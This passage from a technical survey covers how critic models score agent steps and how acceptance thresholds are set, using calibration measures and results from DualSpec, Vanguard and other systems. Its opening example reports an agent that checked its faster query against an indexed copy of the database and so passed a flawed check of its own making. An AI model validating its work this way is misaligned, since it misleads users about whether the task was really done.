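Their main example is a task from Terminal-Bench in which an agent must speed up a slow database query without changing its output. Two agents each wrote a faster query. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results, and its solution was right. The other gave up waiting, made a copy of the database with indexes added, and ran the original query on that. Its solution failed the benchmark's hidden test. Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed the flawed check but described the difference mildly, and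 usually gave both runs the same top grade. Kwok and colleagues repeated the evaluation 100 times:

| Score | Right run higher | Tie | Wrong run higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable grade, out of 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected grade, out of 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected grade, out of 20 | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The expected grade eliminates ties, but it ranks the wrong run higher in 31 cases, which the plain grade never did. A fairer baseline is the plain grade with ties broken by a coin toss, which would get about 56 of the 100 right. Both versions of the expected grade do clearly better than that, so the probabilities contained extra information in this example. However, this is only one pair of runs, which Kwok and colleagues chose as an illustration.

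Pairwise accuracy on Terminal-Bench is how often a successful run scores higher than a failed run at the same task. It rose from 73.1% to 77.5% as the number of grade tokens increased from 1 to 20. A scale with one grade couldn't rank anything, so "1" presumably means using only the most probable grade. The 77.5% seems to come from averaging 16 evaluations, because the figure for a single evaluation is 74.7%.

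It is hard to say how much of this gain reflects better judgement. The test counts a tie as a failure, so any score without ties will look better. Kwok and colleagues also report a signal-to-noise ratio, the average gap between the scores of the right and wrong runs divided by the spread of that gap. It rose only from 0.775 to 0.799. If the gaps roughly follow a bell curve, that increase is worth less than one percentage point of accuracy, so much of the gain probably came from breaking ties.

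The same doubt applies to their workaround for models that don't return probabilities. GPT-5.5 first writes an analysis of both runs and grades each from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash then reads the runs and the analysis, and the system computes the expected grade from Gemini's probabilities. Kwok and colleagues compare this with using GPT-5.5's own grades. The fourth column below is a calculation from their figures that counts half of the ties as right:

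| Evaluations averaged | GPT-5.5's grades: right | GPT-5.5's grades: tied | Right if a coin broke the ties | Two-stage score: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 10.9% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 7.0% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 5.0% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

The second model does no better than a coin flip. A critic with a threshold could similarly accept a random half of the drafts graded 7, which would also give finer control over how many steps go to the large model.

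In robotics, Kwok and colleagues compared a trained robot judge's grades with human grades of the same videos. The judge's ordinary grades differed from the human grades by 1.11 on average, while its expected grades, averaged over eight evaluations, differed by 0.72. Ties can't explain this improvement, but some of it will have come from the averaging.

Kwok and colleagues also improved accuracy by asking separately whether a run met the specification, whether its output had the right form and whether the logs were free of errors. Each criterion alone gave a pairwise accuracy between 75.2% and 76.4%, and the three together gave 78.3%.

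Most of these tests rank finished runs, where the method can be useful even with a fairly weak judge. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among five runs by GPT-5.5, the share of Terminal-Bench tasks solved rose from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1%. Kwok and colleagues also used the score to choose single actions, which is closer to what a critic does. Choosing among nine proposed actions at each step, rather than proposing only one, raised success by 7.0 percentage points on TauBench (to 55.7%) and by 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench (to 54.3%). These experiments had no threshold and no larger model to fall back on, so the figures don't show how well the score would work for rejecting drafts.

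### A verdict after written reasoning

A critic can also write out its reasoning before it gives the verdict, and the software then reads the probability of "Yes" at the end of that reasoning. Lunjun Zhang and colleagues introduced this method in a 2024 paper on "generative verifiers", models trained to judge solutions by predicting the next token. One version answered immediately and another reasoned first.

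When the critic reasons before giving its verdict, the score depends on the reasoning it happens to write. If r is the reasoning, the software reads P(Yes | x, y, r), which can be very different on a second attempt with different reasoning. In the example of the two towns, the critic might reread the page on one attempt and notice that the poet was born in the other town. On another attempt, it might only check that the query is specific and sensible. The first would probably end with "No" and the second with "Yes", each with high probability, because the reasoning has mostly settled the answer by then. A high probability after a single piece of reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the critic would reach the same verdict again.

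The usual remedy is to generate several pieces of reasoning and average the scores:

(1/K) Σ_k P(Yes | x, y, r_k)

The variance of this average is proportional to 1/K, so with 16 independent samples the standard deviation is a quarter of that of a single sample. Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that the critic makes every time.

When the system averages several attempts, the probability is a safer choice than the margin, although the two are interchangeable for a single reading. Suppose three attempts give "Yes" probabilities of 0.999, 0.2 and 0.2, with the rest on "No". The average probability is 0.47, slightly in favour of rejection. The margins are 6.9, −1.4 and −1.4, and their average is 1.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.80, because the one very confident attempt outweighs the other two. Cheng and colleagues saw a related problem when they used scores as weights in a vote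 among answers, where a single extreme score could decide the result.

The verifier that Kwok and colleagues tested also analyses the runs before grading them, so their repeated evaluations are a newer test of this idea. Pairwise accuracy rose from 74.7% with one evaluation to 77.5% with 16 on Terminal-Bench, and from 81.5% with one to 87.4% with eight on pairs of robot videos. The expected grades on Terminal-Bench had no ties even with one evaluation, so at least there the improvement came from better rankings. Most of the improvement came from the first few repeats, which Kwok and colleagues attribute to hard cases on which the verifier makes the same mistake repeatedly.

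In a system like DualSpec, having the critic write out its reasoning brings back the slow decoding it was meant to avoid. Averaging over several samples multiplies the computation, although the samples can run in parallel. With these additions, using the large model to check a step has little advantage over having it write the step.

Cheng and colleagues tried a faster substitute, putting filler text, such as a countdown from 50 to 1, before the verdict. The extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, but the check still takes a single pass because the model only reads the filler. The filler raised the share of problems for which the top-scored answer was right by about 9 percentage points for the model without instruction training and about 3 for the model with it. But it didn't significantly change how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones overall.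 It might therefore help a system like Vanguard choose the best of several drafts, but would probably do little for DualSpec, which has to accept or reject a single draft.

### The same critic with a grade and with a probability

Mao and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of a written grade with a "Yes" probability. In both versions, the same 8-billion-parameter critic judged the same four drafts per step. In one, it graded each draft from 0 to 9, as in SpecReason. In the other, the software read the critic's probability of answering "Yes" to Vanguard's question. About the same share of steps went to the large model in both versions, as in the screenshot tests.

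| Score from the 8B critic | Mind2Web: steps right | AndroidControl: steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Grade from 0 to 9 | 62.8% | 44.2% |
| Probability of "Yes" | 65.3% | 44.0% |
| *(8B model working alone)* | 63.8% | 48.8% |

On Mind2Web, the probability did better by 2.5 percentage points, or about 45 of 1,795 steps. On AndroidControl, the two versions differed by one step out of 525. Mao and colleagues don't report a significance test comparing the two versions.

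Even the Mind2Web result may not be due to the type of score. The two versions also used different questions, and only Vanguard's included an instruction to check the element on the screenshot and any typed value. When Mao and colleagues reversed the question for their own judge, success on the same steps changed by 2.0 points, so wording could explain most of the gap.

The probability also had less of an advantage here than its many decimal places suggest, because nearly all of this critic's probabilities were close to 0 or 1. On AndroidControl, the system did worse than the 8B model alone, whichever score it used, so a finer scale didn't make up for the critic's poor judgement.

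## Whether the score can be read as a probability

The critic gave the search for the station's architect a margin of 1.39, which the logistic function converts to 0.80. This number describes how the critic divides its probability between two words, and the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the search has an 80% chance of being a good step. Finding out whether 80% of drafts with this score are right requires counting how many of them are.

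### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if it matches how often drafts with that score are right, so that about 80% of the drafts scored 0.8 are right. It discriminates well if right drafts tend to score higher than wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). We sort the drafts into bins by score, often ten of equal width, and compare the average score in each bin, conf(b), with the share of its drafts that are right, acc(b). The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of drafts n_b in each bin (N is the total):

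ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Suppose a critic scores 600 drafts at about 0.95, and 80% of them are right. It scores another 400 at about 0.35, and 30% of those are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a right draft scores higher than a wrong one, which was also used in the screenshot tests.

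A critic that gives a score of 0.8 to each of 1,000 drafts, 800 of which are right, has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its scores can't be used to separate right drafts from wrong ones. If the critic instead gives every right draft 0.99 and every wrong draft 0.97, a threshold of 0.98 separates them perfectly, but the scores can't be read as probabilities. A score of 0.97 would imply a 3% risk of error, when in fact every draft with that score is wrong. With ten equal-width bins, this critic's ECE is about 0.19.

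Something like the useless critic does occur in practice. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) warn in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that the ECE can be deceptively low when all the scores collapse to a value near the average accuracy. Good ranking doesn't guarantee calibration either. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, however badly it distorts the scores.

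DualSpec only needs its score to distinguish good steps from bad ones. Zhong and colleagues chose the threshold by trying values on held-out questions, which works even if the score isn't a calibrated probability. Calibration matters to someone who wants to infer an error rate from the threshold, for example that at most 10% of the steps accepted at 0.9 are wrong.

### What DualSpec's scores show

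Zhong and colleagues tested their score on whole runs by taking each run's average step score and its 25th percentile, the score that a quarter of the steps fall below. Two large critics, with 72 and 32 billion parameters, scored each step drafted by a smaller model of the same family. Runs that ended in a right answer scored higher on both measures than runs that ended in a wrong one, on both benchmarks and with both critics.

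So the score does carry information about success, but the critic may still be unable to pick out a bad step. For example, a critic that can only tell hard questions from easy ones might give every step a margin of 3 on easy questions and 1 on hard ones. If the agent tends to fail on the hard questions, successful runs will have higher margins on average than failed runs, even though the margins don't show which step in a run went wrong.

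Averaging also makes a weak score look stronger. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve, and steps in successful runs score 0.3 standard deviations higher on average than steps in failed runs. A single step from a successful run outscores one from a failed run 58% of the time. If the steps were independent, the average over 20 steps would be higher for the successful run 83% of the time.

The 25th percentile is meant to emphasise the weak parts of a run, but it can't isolate one fatal step. In a run of 20 steps, it is roughly the fifth-lowest score. If the agent confuses the poet's two towns at step six and then searches sensibly for the wrong station, the score of step six hardly affects the result.

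Measuring how many accepted steps are wrong requires labels for individual steps, and Zhong and colleagues report no such error rate. It also requires a definition of "right". *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) gives one for process reward models: the chance that the model reaches a correct final answer if it continues from the current step. One could estimate this chance by finishing the task many times from that step. Even state-of-the-art process reward models often overestimated it.

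### Scores near zero and one

Mao and colleagues have labels for single steps because their benchmarks record a correct action for each. On Mind2Web, they measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of the score given to the best of four drafts. The ECE was 0.282 for the 8B critic, 0.272 for a process reward model that reads images, and 0.106 for Vanguard's own judge. The 8B critic's scores were almost all near zero or one, and its top score was above 0.95 on 77% of the steps.

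They conclude that a threshold on such scores "either accepts or rejects nearly everything". Their own results on phone tasks show that this is a bit too strong:

| Threshold on the 8B critic | Steps rejected | Threshold on Vanguard's judge | Steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 10% | 0.31 | 6% |
| 0.047 | 20% | 0.50 | 19% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 0.62 | 28% |
| 0.50 | 35% | 0.69 | 36% |

The 8B critic can reject 10% or 20% of the steps, but only at thresholds that make no sense as probabilities. Read as a probability, a threshold of 0.005 accepts any draft with at least a 0.5% chance of being right. Someone who chose thresholds by intuition, say 0.5 or 0.7, would never find the setting that rejects 20% of the steps.

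The threshold is easier to tune on the log-probability margin, because the four thresholds in the first column correspond to well-spaced margins of −5.3, −3.0, −1.1 and 0. This is a practical reason to use the margin, as DualSpec does, though it doesn't change the order of the drafts or correct the critic's mistakes.

Extreme scores aren't a fault in themselves, since an ideal critic would give every right draft a 1 and every wrong draft a 0. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) uses the term "sharpness" for how close scores are to 0 or 1. It examines a cheap verifier for maths answers whose scores were on average about 0.45 to 0.47 away from 0.5, out of a possible 0.5. Thresholds on these scores could settle a large share of cases, with far fewer calls to an expensive verifier and little loss of accuracy.

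The 8B critic in the Vanguard tests gave high-confidence verdicts that were often wrong. On household tasks its AUROC was 0.666, against 0.859 for Vanguard's judge. GUI-Critic-R1, which was trained specifically to judge on-screen actions, had the same problem. Its verdicts were almost always certain, but its AUROC on Mind2Web was only 0.583. The best threshold Mao and colleagues found for it on development data sent every step to the large model.

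### Are confident verdicts usually right?

Liu and He are more optimistic about confident critics, even small ones. In ConfSpec, the small model first judges whether its own draft means the same as the large model's version of the step. If it gives its verdict a probability of at least 0.9, say, the verdict stands, and otherwise the large model decides. On competition maths problems, they measured how often the small model's verdict agreed with the large model's:

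| Small model | Agreement, all verdicts | Agreement at confidence of 0.9 or more | Share of cases this confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B | 56% | 81% | 61% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 71% | 87% | 85% |

Confidence is clearly informative here, but the table doesn't support Liu and He's stronger claim that the small models are "surprisingly well-calibrated". A calibrated model would be right at least 90% of the time when its confidence is at least 0.9, and these models fell short of that by at least 9 and 3 points.

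The figures for Qwen3 are also inconsistent. If 87% of the verdicts agree in a group that makes up 85% of the cases, overall agreement must be at least 74%, but the reported figure is 71%. Perhaps the columns come from different samples. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

Another limitation is that the comparison measures agreement with the large model, which can be wrong. If both models overlook the same difference between two steps, the comparison counts that as a success.

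ConfSpec's rule depends on the small model being less confident when its verdict is wrong. This is a different ability from scoring right drafts above wrong ones, and Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, show that a model can be better at one than the other. They tested Jev, the commercial model that Vanguard uses as its judge, on 495 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Jev's probabilities separated supported claims from unsupported ones better than they separated its own right verdicts from its wrong ones. Sending the claims Jev was unsure about to GPT-6 Astra worked no better than sending the same number at random. Better selection could have helped, because the two models disagreed on 75 claims, of which Jev got 41 right and GPT-6 Astra got 34.

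The results are worse for judges that write an analysis before the verdict. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini gave its verdict token a probability above 0.999 in over 99% of cases on public benchmarks. Its confidence hardly distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones on two fact-checking sets (AUROC 0.52 and 0.51), and on news summaries it tended to be higher for wrong verdicts (0.37). Three Qwen3.5 models were also more confident when they were wrong. GPT-4.1-mini did better on data from the researchers' own company, where its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.995 depending on the question. The problem may be less severe for DualSpec's critic, which answers immediately, so written reasoning can't settle its verdict in advance.

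### Where the overconfidence comes from

In "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues asked language models to label their own answers as true or false, and used the probability of "True" as a measure of confidence. The results were encouraging. But a year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's calibration got worse after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, part of which rewards answers that people prefer.

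The training objectives plausibly explain this. A raw model learns to predict text, and its penalty is smallest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 70% of similar passages continue with "Yes", the best probability for "Yes" is 0.7. Training on people's preferences rewards the preferred answer, with no similar reward for leaving 30% of the probability on the alternative.

Müller and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 comparison on open models from five providers, using the probabilities of the answer letters in multiple-choice tests. Many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether or not it was right. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral did the same, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities spread out. One of DualSpec's two critics is a Qwen3 model, but the Qwen3 models in this test wrote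 long reasoning before the letter, which DualSpec's critic doesn't do.

When a language model judges someone else's work, it tends to be overconfident too. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 14 models choose between a correct answer and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.45 when they read its confidence from the token probabilities, 0.39 when they asked for a number and 0.47 when they repeated the question ten times. The overconfidence didn't depend much on how they measured it. Stronger judges did better, and the best, Qwen3-235B, had an ECE of 0.12 for its stated confidence. However, the pairs were chosen to be hard. Some models also scored far below 50% on a choice between two answers, which suggests that the scoring counted other responses as failures besides wrong choices. That would inflate the calibration error.

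Calibration varies widely between models even when the method is the same, so it needs to be measured for each new critic. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), models judged their own answers to science questions, and the score was the probability they assigned to "True". The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.06 and 0.08 for Phi-2, depending on the prompt, and between 0.32 and 0.34 for a distilled DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters.

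Scores that a model writes out are no more reliable as probabilities. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that an untrained Qwen3-8B verifier gave most answers the top grade of 10, and was right about half the time at every grade. Afrin and Shihab asked eight small judges for a probability between 0 and 1 and found an average ECE of 0.39. They also computed the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and a judge that always says 0.5 gets 0.25. The small judges averaged 0.41, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 0.23.

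### Refitting the scores

If a critic ranks drafts well but overstates its confidence, we can correct the numbers afterwards. Platt scaling, the standard method, puts the margin s through a logistic curve with two adjustable constants:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

We collect drafts we know are right or wrong, and choose the a and b that make those outcomes most probable. For an overconfident critic, a is usually below 1, which moves the scores away from 0 and 1. With a = 0.4 and b = −0.5, the score of a draft with a margin of 4 falls from 0.98 to 0.75. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that fixes b at 0 and adjusts only a.

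In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), Platt scaling reduced a verifier's ECE from 0.111 to 0.060 on 484 answers that weren't used for the fit. But the curve always rises when a is positive, so it can't change the order in which the critic ranks the drafts. Scaling makes a threshold on the score match a probability more closely, but it doesn't improve the critic's judgement. Qi and colleagues make the same point about their nearly constant probabilities, which no curve could turn into a useful signal.

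The threshold also has to change when the scores do. In the example, a threshold of 0.9 required a margin of 2.2 before the refit and 6.7 after it, so leaving it at 0.9 would reject many more drafts. Afrin and Shihab saw this happen with a fixed threshold of 0.5. A curve fitted on other kinds of task cut the share of answers the system accepted from 74% to 37% and increased the average cost of its decisions.

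Such a curve can also make the scores less accurate on a new kind of task. In their tests, Platt scaling fitted on one kind of task and applied to another made the Brier score worse in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling with 16 labelled examples from the new task made it worse in 9% of cases. It still left an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25, so a few labels help but don't make the scores reliable as probabilities.

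For DualSpec, the hard part would be getting the labels. Mind2Web has a recorded action to compare each draft with, but a research question has no such list of correct searches. It is easy to record whether each run ended in a correct answer, but a curve fitted to those outcomes would estimate the chance that the run succeeds, not the chance that the step is correct.

### Choosing the best of several drafts

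Vanguard's critic scores four drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, which inflates the winning score. Suppose each draft has a 60% chance of being right, and the critic scores it 0.4 or 0.8 at random with equal probability. For a single draft, the errors cancel out and the average score is 0.6, which matches the accuracy. Picking the highest of four scores favors the ones that are too high. The winner's score is 0.8 unless all four drafts get 0.4, which happens once in 16 cases, but the winner is still right only 60% of the time.

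That critic was already badly calibrated because its score did not depend on the draft. But the same thing can happen to a critic that is perfectly calibrated on single drafts. Suppose half the steps are easy, so that every draft is right, and half are hard, so that every draft is wrong. The critic gives a right draft 0.8 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0.2. It gives a wrong draft 0.2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0.8. Exactly 80% of single drafts scored 0.8 are right. On a hard step with four drafts, however, the critic has four chances to give a wrong draft 0.8, and it does so at least once in 59% of cases. As a result, only 63% of winners scored 0.8 are right.

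Mao and colleagues recognise the problem. They point out that if the scores r are calibrated for the winning drafts, the share of accepted steps that are wrong is the average of 1 − r over those steps, which can't exceed 1 − τ. They measured the ECE on winners for this reason, so the 0.106 already includes the inflation. They also score identical actions only once, so there is nothing to choose between on the 40% of Mind2Web steps where all four drafts agree.

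If the winners' scores can be off by as much as ε, the limit becomes 1 − τ + ε. The ECE is the wrong value to use for ε because it is an average over all scores, while ε is the largest gap at any score above the threshold. The same score can also correspond to different accuracy on different tasks. On Mind2Web, winners scored above 0.9 were right 84% of the time, while on the household tasks, winners scored between 0.9 and 0.95 were right 99% of the time.

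The scores look less well calibrated on the phone tasks. At a threshold of 0.5, Vanguard's judge accepted the draft on 81% of steps, and 51.3% of those drafts were right. A threshold of 0.5 allows up to half of the accepted drafts to be wrong, so this result is just within the limit. The rejection rates at higher thresholds in the table above, however, imply that the accepted drafts had an average score of at least 0.66. The judge therefore overstated their chances of being right by about 15 points or more, although some of the gap may come from reasonable actions that the benchmark counts as wrong because they differ from the recorded one.

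## Setting the acceptance threshold

Turning the verification score into a decision requires a threshold τ. Few critics give scores that are reliable probabilities, so most designers choose τ by trying values on tasks outside the final test.

### Trying out thresholds

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the worker on the held-out tasks and have the critic score every draft.
2. Choose candidate thresholds. Mao and colleagues use quantiles of the scores, such as the value that 20% of the drafts fall below, and add 0.5. Quantiles still work when nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, where an even grid would miss most of the useful settings.
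3. Measure the accuracy and the intervention rate at each candidate, and plot one against the other.
4. Pick one value and keep it fixed from then on.

Thresholds are easy to compare on benchmarks such as Mind2Web and AndroidControl, where every step starts from the recorded history, whatever the agent did before. One set of stored drafts and scores therefore gives the result for every threshold. In a live research agent, a rewritten search brings back different pages and changes all the later steps, so testing another threshold requires running the tasks again.

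For DualSpec, Zhong and colleagues looked for the threshold τ that accepts the most drafts without lowering the accuracy of the final answers. They tuned τ on a held-out part of GAIA so that the large model rewrote about 20% of the steps, then reused the value on two other research benchmarks. They note that the scale of the score depends on the critic, so presumably each of their two critics got its own value. In their sweep, accuracy rose as the large model rewrote more steps, and levelled off when it rewrote 20 to 30% of them, at about the accuracy the large model would reach alone. The exact point is uncertain because, with 103 questions and an accuracy of 63%, the standard error is almost 5 percentage points.

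*SSR* (2025) runs several SpecReason-style attempts at the same maths problem in parallel. Its critic grades steps from 0 to 9, and the threshold is 7 because just over 20% of the steps get a lower grade. Testing different thresholds on AIME, a set of competition problems, also supported 7. AIME was also one of the benchmarks in the final test, which could make the result look better than it is, though probably not by much because only one number was chosen. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) also picked thresholds on its test data, for a pair of models that grade students' work, and cross-validation showed that this had a negligible effect.

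*SSR* also includes a rerun of the single-attempt method at two thresholds. The table gives accuracy and the average time per problem:

| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 7 | 32.2% (83 s) | 76.0% (19 s) | 60.9% (50 s) |
| Threshold 9 | 47.8% (147 s) | 78.0% (44 s) | 70.3% (107 s) |
| *(Large model alone)* | 38.9% (124 s) | 87.3% (70 s) | 63.7% (108 s) |

Raising the threshold to 9 improved accuracy by 15.6 points on AIME but by only 2 on MATH-500, where the time more than doubled and accuracy stayed well below the large model's. A cap on answer length lowered the large model's scores, especially on AIME, which helps explain how the pair could beat it. The suitable threshold differs across the three benchmarks, even though all of them consist of maths problems.

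In *Reducing Latency of LLM Search Agent via Speculation-based Algorithm-System Co-Design*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that starts a task by acting without reasoning, while a model rates its proposed actions from 1 to 5. Once every proposal for a step scores below a threshold, the agent switches to a slower phase in which it reasons before acting. Accuracy stopped improving above a threshold of 3, but the running time kept growing.

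It makes sense that these curves flatten. Raising τ slightly sends the large model the drafts that were just above the old threshold. At first these are drafts the critic scored very low, most of them wrong, and rewriting them usually helps. Later they are drafts that are right as often as the large model's own steps, and rewriting them gains nothing. Beyond that point accuracy can even fall. On AndroidControl, Vanguard got 51.0% of steps right when the large model rewrote 19% of them, 50.5% when it rewrote 36%, and 48.8% when it wrote them all. (The first two figures differ by only two or three steps.)

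The 20 to 30% range isn't a general rule. With the 8B critic on the same phone tasks, accuracy was still rising slowly at an intervention rate of 42%, and at 46.9% it remained below the 8B model's accuracy alone.

### The price of a wrong step

A sweep shows which combinations of accuracy and expense are available, but choosing among them requires a view on how bad a mistake is. Suppose a wrong step costs L and having the large model rewrite a step costs c, in the same unit, such as seconds or dollars. The draft is right with probability p, and the large model's version would be right with probability q. The expected costs are:

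- Accept the draft: (1 − p) × L
- Rewrite it: c + (1 − q) × L

Accepting is at least as cheap when (1 − p) × L ≤ c + (1 − q) × L, which simplifies to

p ≥ q − c/L

With q = 0.9, c = 1 and L = 10, the system should accept actions at 0.8 or above, a margin of 1.39. If we can take its score as a probability, the search for the station's architect is exactly at this threshold. Accepting it has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and rewriting it has an expected loss of 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.

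| Cost of a wrong step (L) | Large model right (q) | Accept at | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.41 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 2.09 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 2.09 |

The threshold should be higher when errors do more harm or the fallback is better, but it never exceeds q, however large L is. If the large model is right 90% of the time, a draft with a 92% chance of being right should stay even if a mistake would be disastrous, because the large model's rewrite is more likely to be wrong. If an 8% risk of error is too high, the system needs a better fallback, such as asking a person.

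Narasimhan and colleagues derive an older, related rule, Chow's rule (1970), which hands a case over when the expected loss from keeping it exceeds a fixed cost. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) gives a threshold of 1 − c/L, which is the rule above when the fallback is always right. In the example, this threshold is 0.9 instead of 0.8, so a system with a fallible large model would lose money on every draft it rewrote that scored between 0.8 and 0.9.

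*Act or Escalate?* also proves that the expected cost rises with the bias in the estimate of p. If a critic overstates every probability by 0.15, a threshold of 0.8 lets in drafts with a 65% chance of being right. Accepting such a draft has an expected cost of 3.5, while rewriting it would cost 2.

The value of q is also easy to get wrong, because the steps the worker gets wrong tend to be hard for the large model too. In the household tasks, Mao and colleagues found that the 8B model was right on 82% of the steps where Vanguard accepted the draft, but on only 54% of the steps it rejected. Using the overall figure of 74% for q would overestimate how much rewriting helps. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) reports a related result for chains of increasingly expensive models. When simulated scores reflected only the current model's errors, chains of more than two models improved accuracy on four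 of five benchmarks. The improvement disappeared when the scores also reflected difficulty shared by the models, even at the same AUROC.

L is the hardest of the three to estimate, and it varies within a task. Huang and colleagues argue that a search agent's early mistakes do little harm, since a poor query still tends to return something relevant. Later steps can't repair a wrong final answer. The rule therefore suggests a low threshold for early searches and a high one for final answers, whereas DualSpec applies the same τ to both.

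With labelled steps, you can add up the costs at each threshold without using the probabilities. The table shows these totals for Vanguard on AndroidControl, with c = 1. They are calculated from the results that Mao and colleagues report, and they leave out drafting and judging, which cost the same at every threshold.

| Threshold | Steps rewritten | Steps right | Cost per step if L = 2 | Cost per step if L = 10 |
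|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accept all) | 0% | 44.4% | 1.11 | 5.56 |
| 0.31 | 6% | 47.8% | **1.10** | 5.28 |
| 0.50 | 19% | 51.0% | 1.17 | **5.09** |
| 0.62 | 28% | 50.7% | 1.27 | 5.21 |
| 0.69 | 36% | 50.5% | 1.35 | 5.31 |

The fallback is barely worth having if a mistake is only as bad as two rewrites, but if a mistake is as bad as ten, 0.50 is the best of these settings. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows the same choice on a plot of error against the share of cases handed to the larger model, which it calls a deferral curve. For any given penalty on using the larger model, the best point on the curve is where error plus the penalty times that share is lowest.

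### Taking a threshold to a new task

A threshold tuned on one task can be far off on another. In the Vanguard tests, the 8B critic needed a threshold of 0.94 (a margin of 2.75) to send 22 to 23% of the steps to the large model on Mind2Web's web tasks. To send 20% on AndroidControl's phone tasks, it needed 0.047 (a margin of −3.0). Using the web threshold on the phone tasks would have the large model rewrite over 42% of the steps, while using the phone threshold on the web tasks would have it rewrite at most 16%.

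The critic's overall rejection rate can change even when the critic and the threshold stay the same. One cause is a change in the share of drafts that are right. The critic from the earlier example rejects 10% of right drafts and 70% of wrong ones, so it rejects 13% of all drafts if 95% are right, 22% if 80% are right, and 40% if half are right.

In the Vanguard tests, with one draft per step and a threshold of 0.5, the 8B critic rejected about 34% of the web drafts and 53% of the phone drafts. The worker's lower accuracy on the phone can explain only part of this 19-point rise. The worker was right on 43% of the web steps and 32% of the phone steps. If the critic had rejected correct drafts at the same rate on both tasks, and wrong drafts at the same rate on both, that 11-point drop could have added at most 11 points to the rejection rate. The rest must come from the critic scoring phone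 actions differently from web actions of the same quality.

When only the mix changes, the correction is simple. If a critic is calibrated on tasks where 80% of the drafts are right, a score of 0.80 means it found no evidence either way. On tasks where half the drafts are right, the same lack of evidence should give 0.50. To keep the same standard, the threshold on the margin has to rise by the difference in log-odds, here ln 4 − ln 1 = 1.39. This correction doesn't help with the other cause, because the mix alone isn't enough to predict how a critic will score an unfamiliar kind of action.

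Resetting τ on each task to keep the intervention rate constant requires no labels, only a few hundred scores, but the quality of the accepted drafts then varies between tasks. At a rate of 22%, the system rejects 220 of every 1,000 drafts. If 500 are wrong, even a perfect critic leaves 280 wrong drafts among the 780 it accepts, or 36%. If only 50 are wrong, at least 170 of the rewrites are unnecessary. Zhong and colleagues avoid this on their other benchmarks by reusing the same τ and letting the intervention rate change.

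Mao and colleagues argue that Vanguard's better calibrated scores let the same threshold work in new settings. The evidence within Mind2Web is good. A threshold of 0.5 sent 23% of steps to the large model on the development data, 26% on new tasks and 23% on new websites.

The phone results are weaker than they look. At the same threshold, the critic rejected 19% of the phone drafts, a share similar to that on the web. But the phone drafts were worse, so a good critic should have rejected more of them. The reported counts imply that about 72% of the accepted drafts were right on Mind2Web, compared with 51% on AndroidControl. When Mao and colleagues used the 0.5 threshold from AndroidControl on live phone apps without retuning it, the intervention rate rose to 29%, and the system completed about as many tasks as the 8B model alone.

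The mix can also change during a single task. Huang and colleagues found that actions proposed without reasoning matched the agent's reasoned actions 73% of the time in the first step and as little as 11% of the time later on. A different action isn't necessarily wrong, but a critic with a fixed threshold will probably be checking worse drafts as the task goes on.

The safest approach is to set the threshold using labelled drafts from the new task. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) accepts confident verdicts from the judge that Vanguard uses and passes the rest to a stronger judge. It sets its threshold on labelled items from the workload it is meant for.

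### Two thresholds with a better check between them

So far there have been two options for a draft, running it or rewriting it. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* adds a third option, a slower but more reliable check, such as running code or asking a person. The draft then runs only if it passes.

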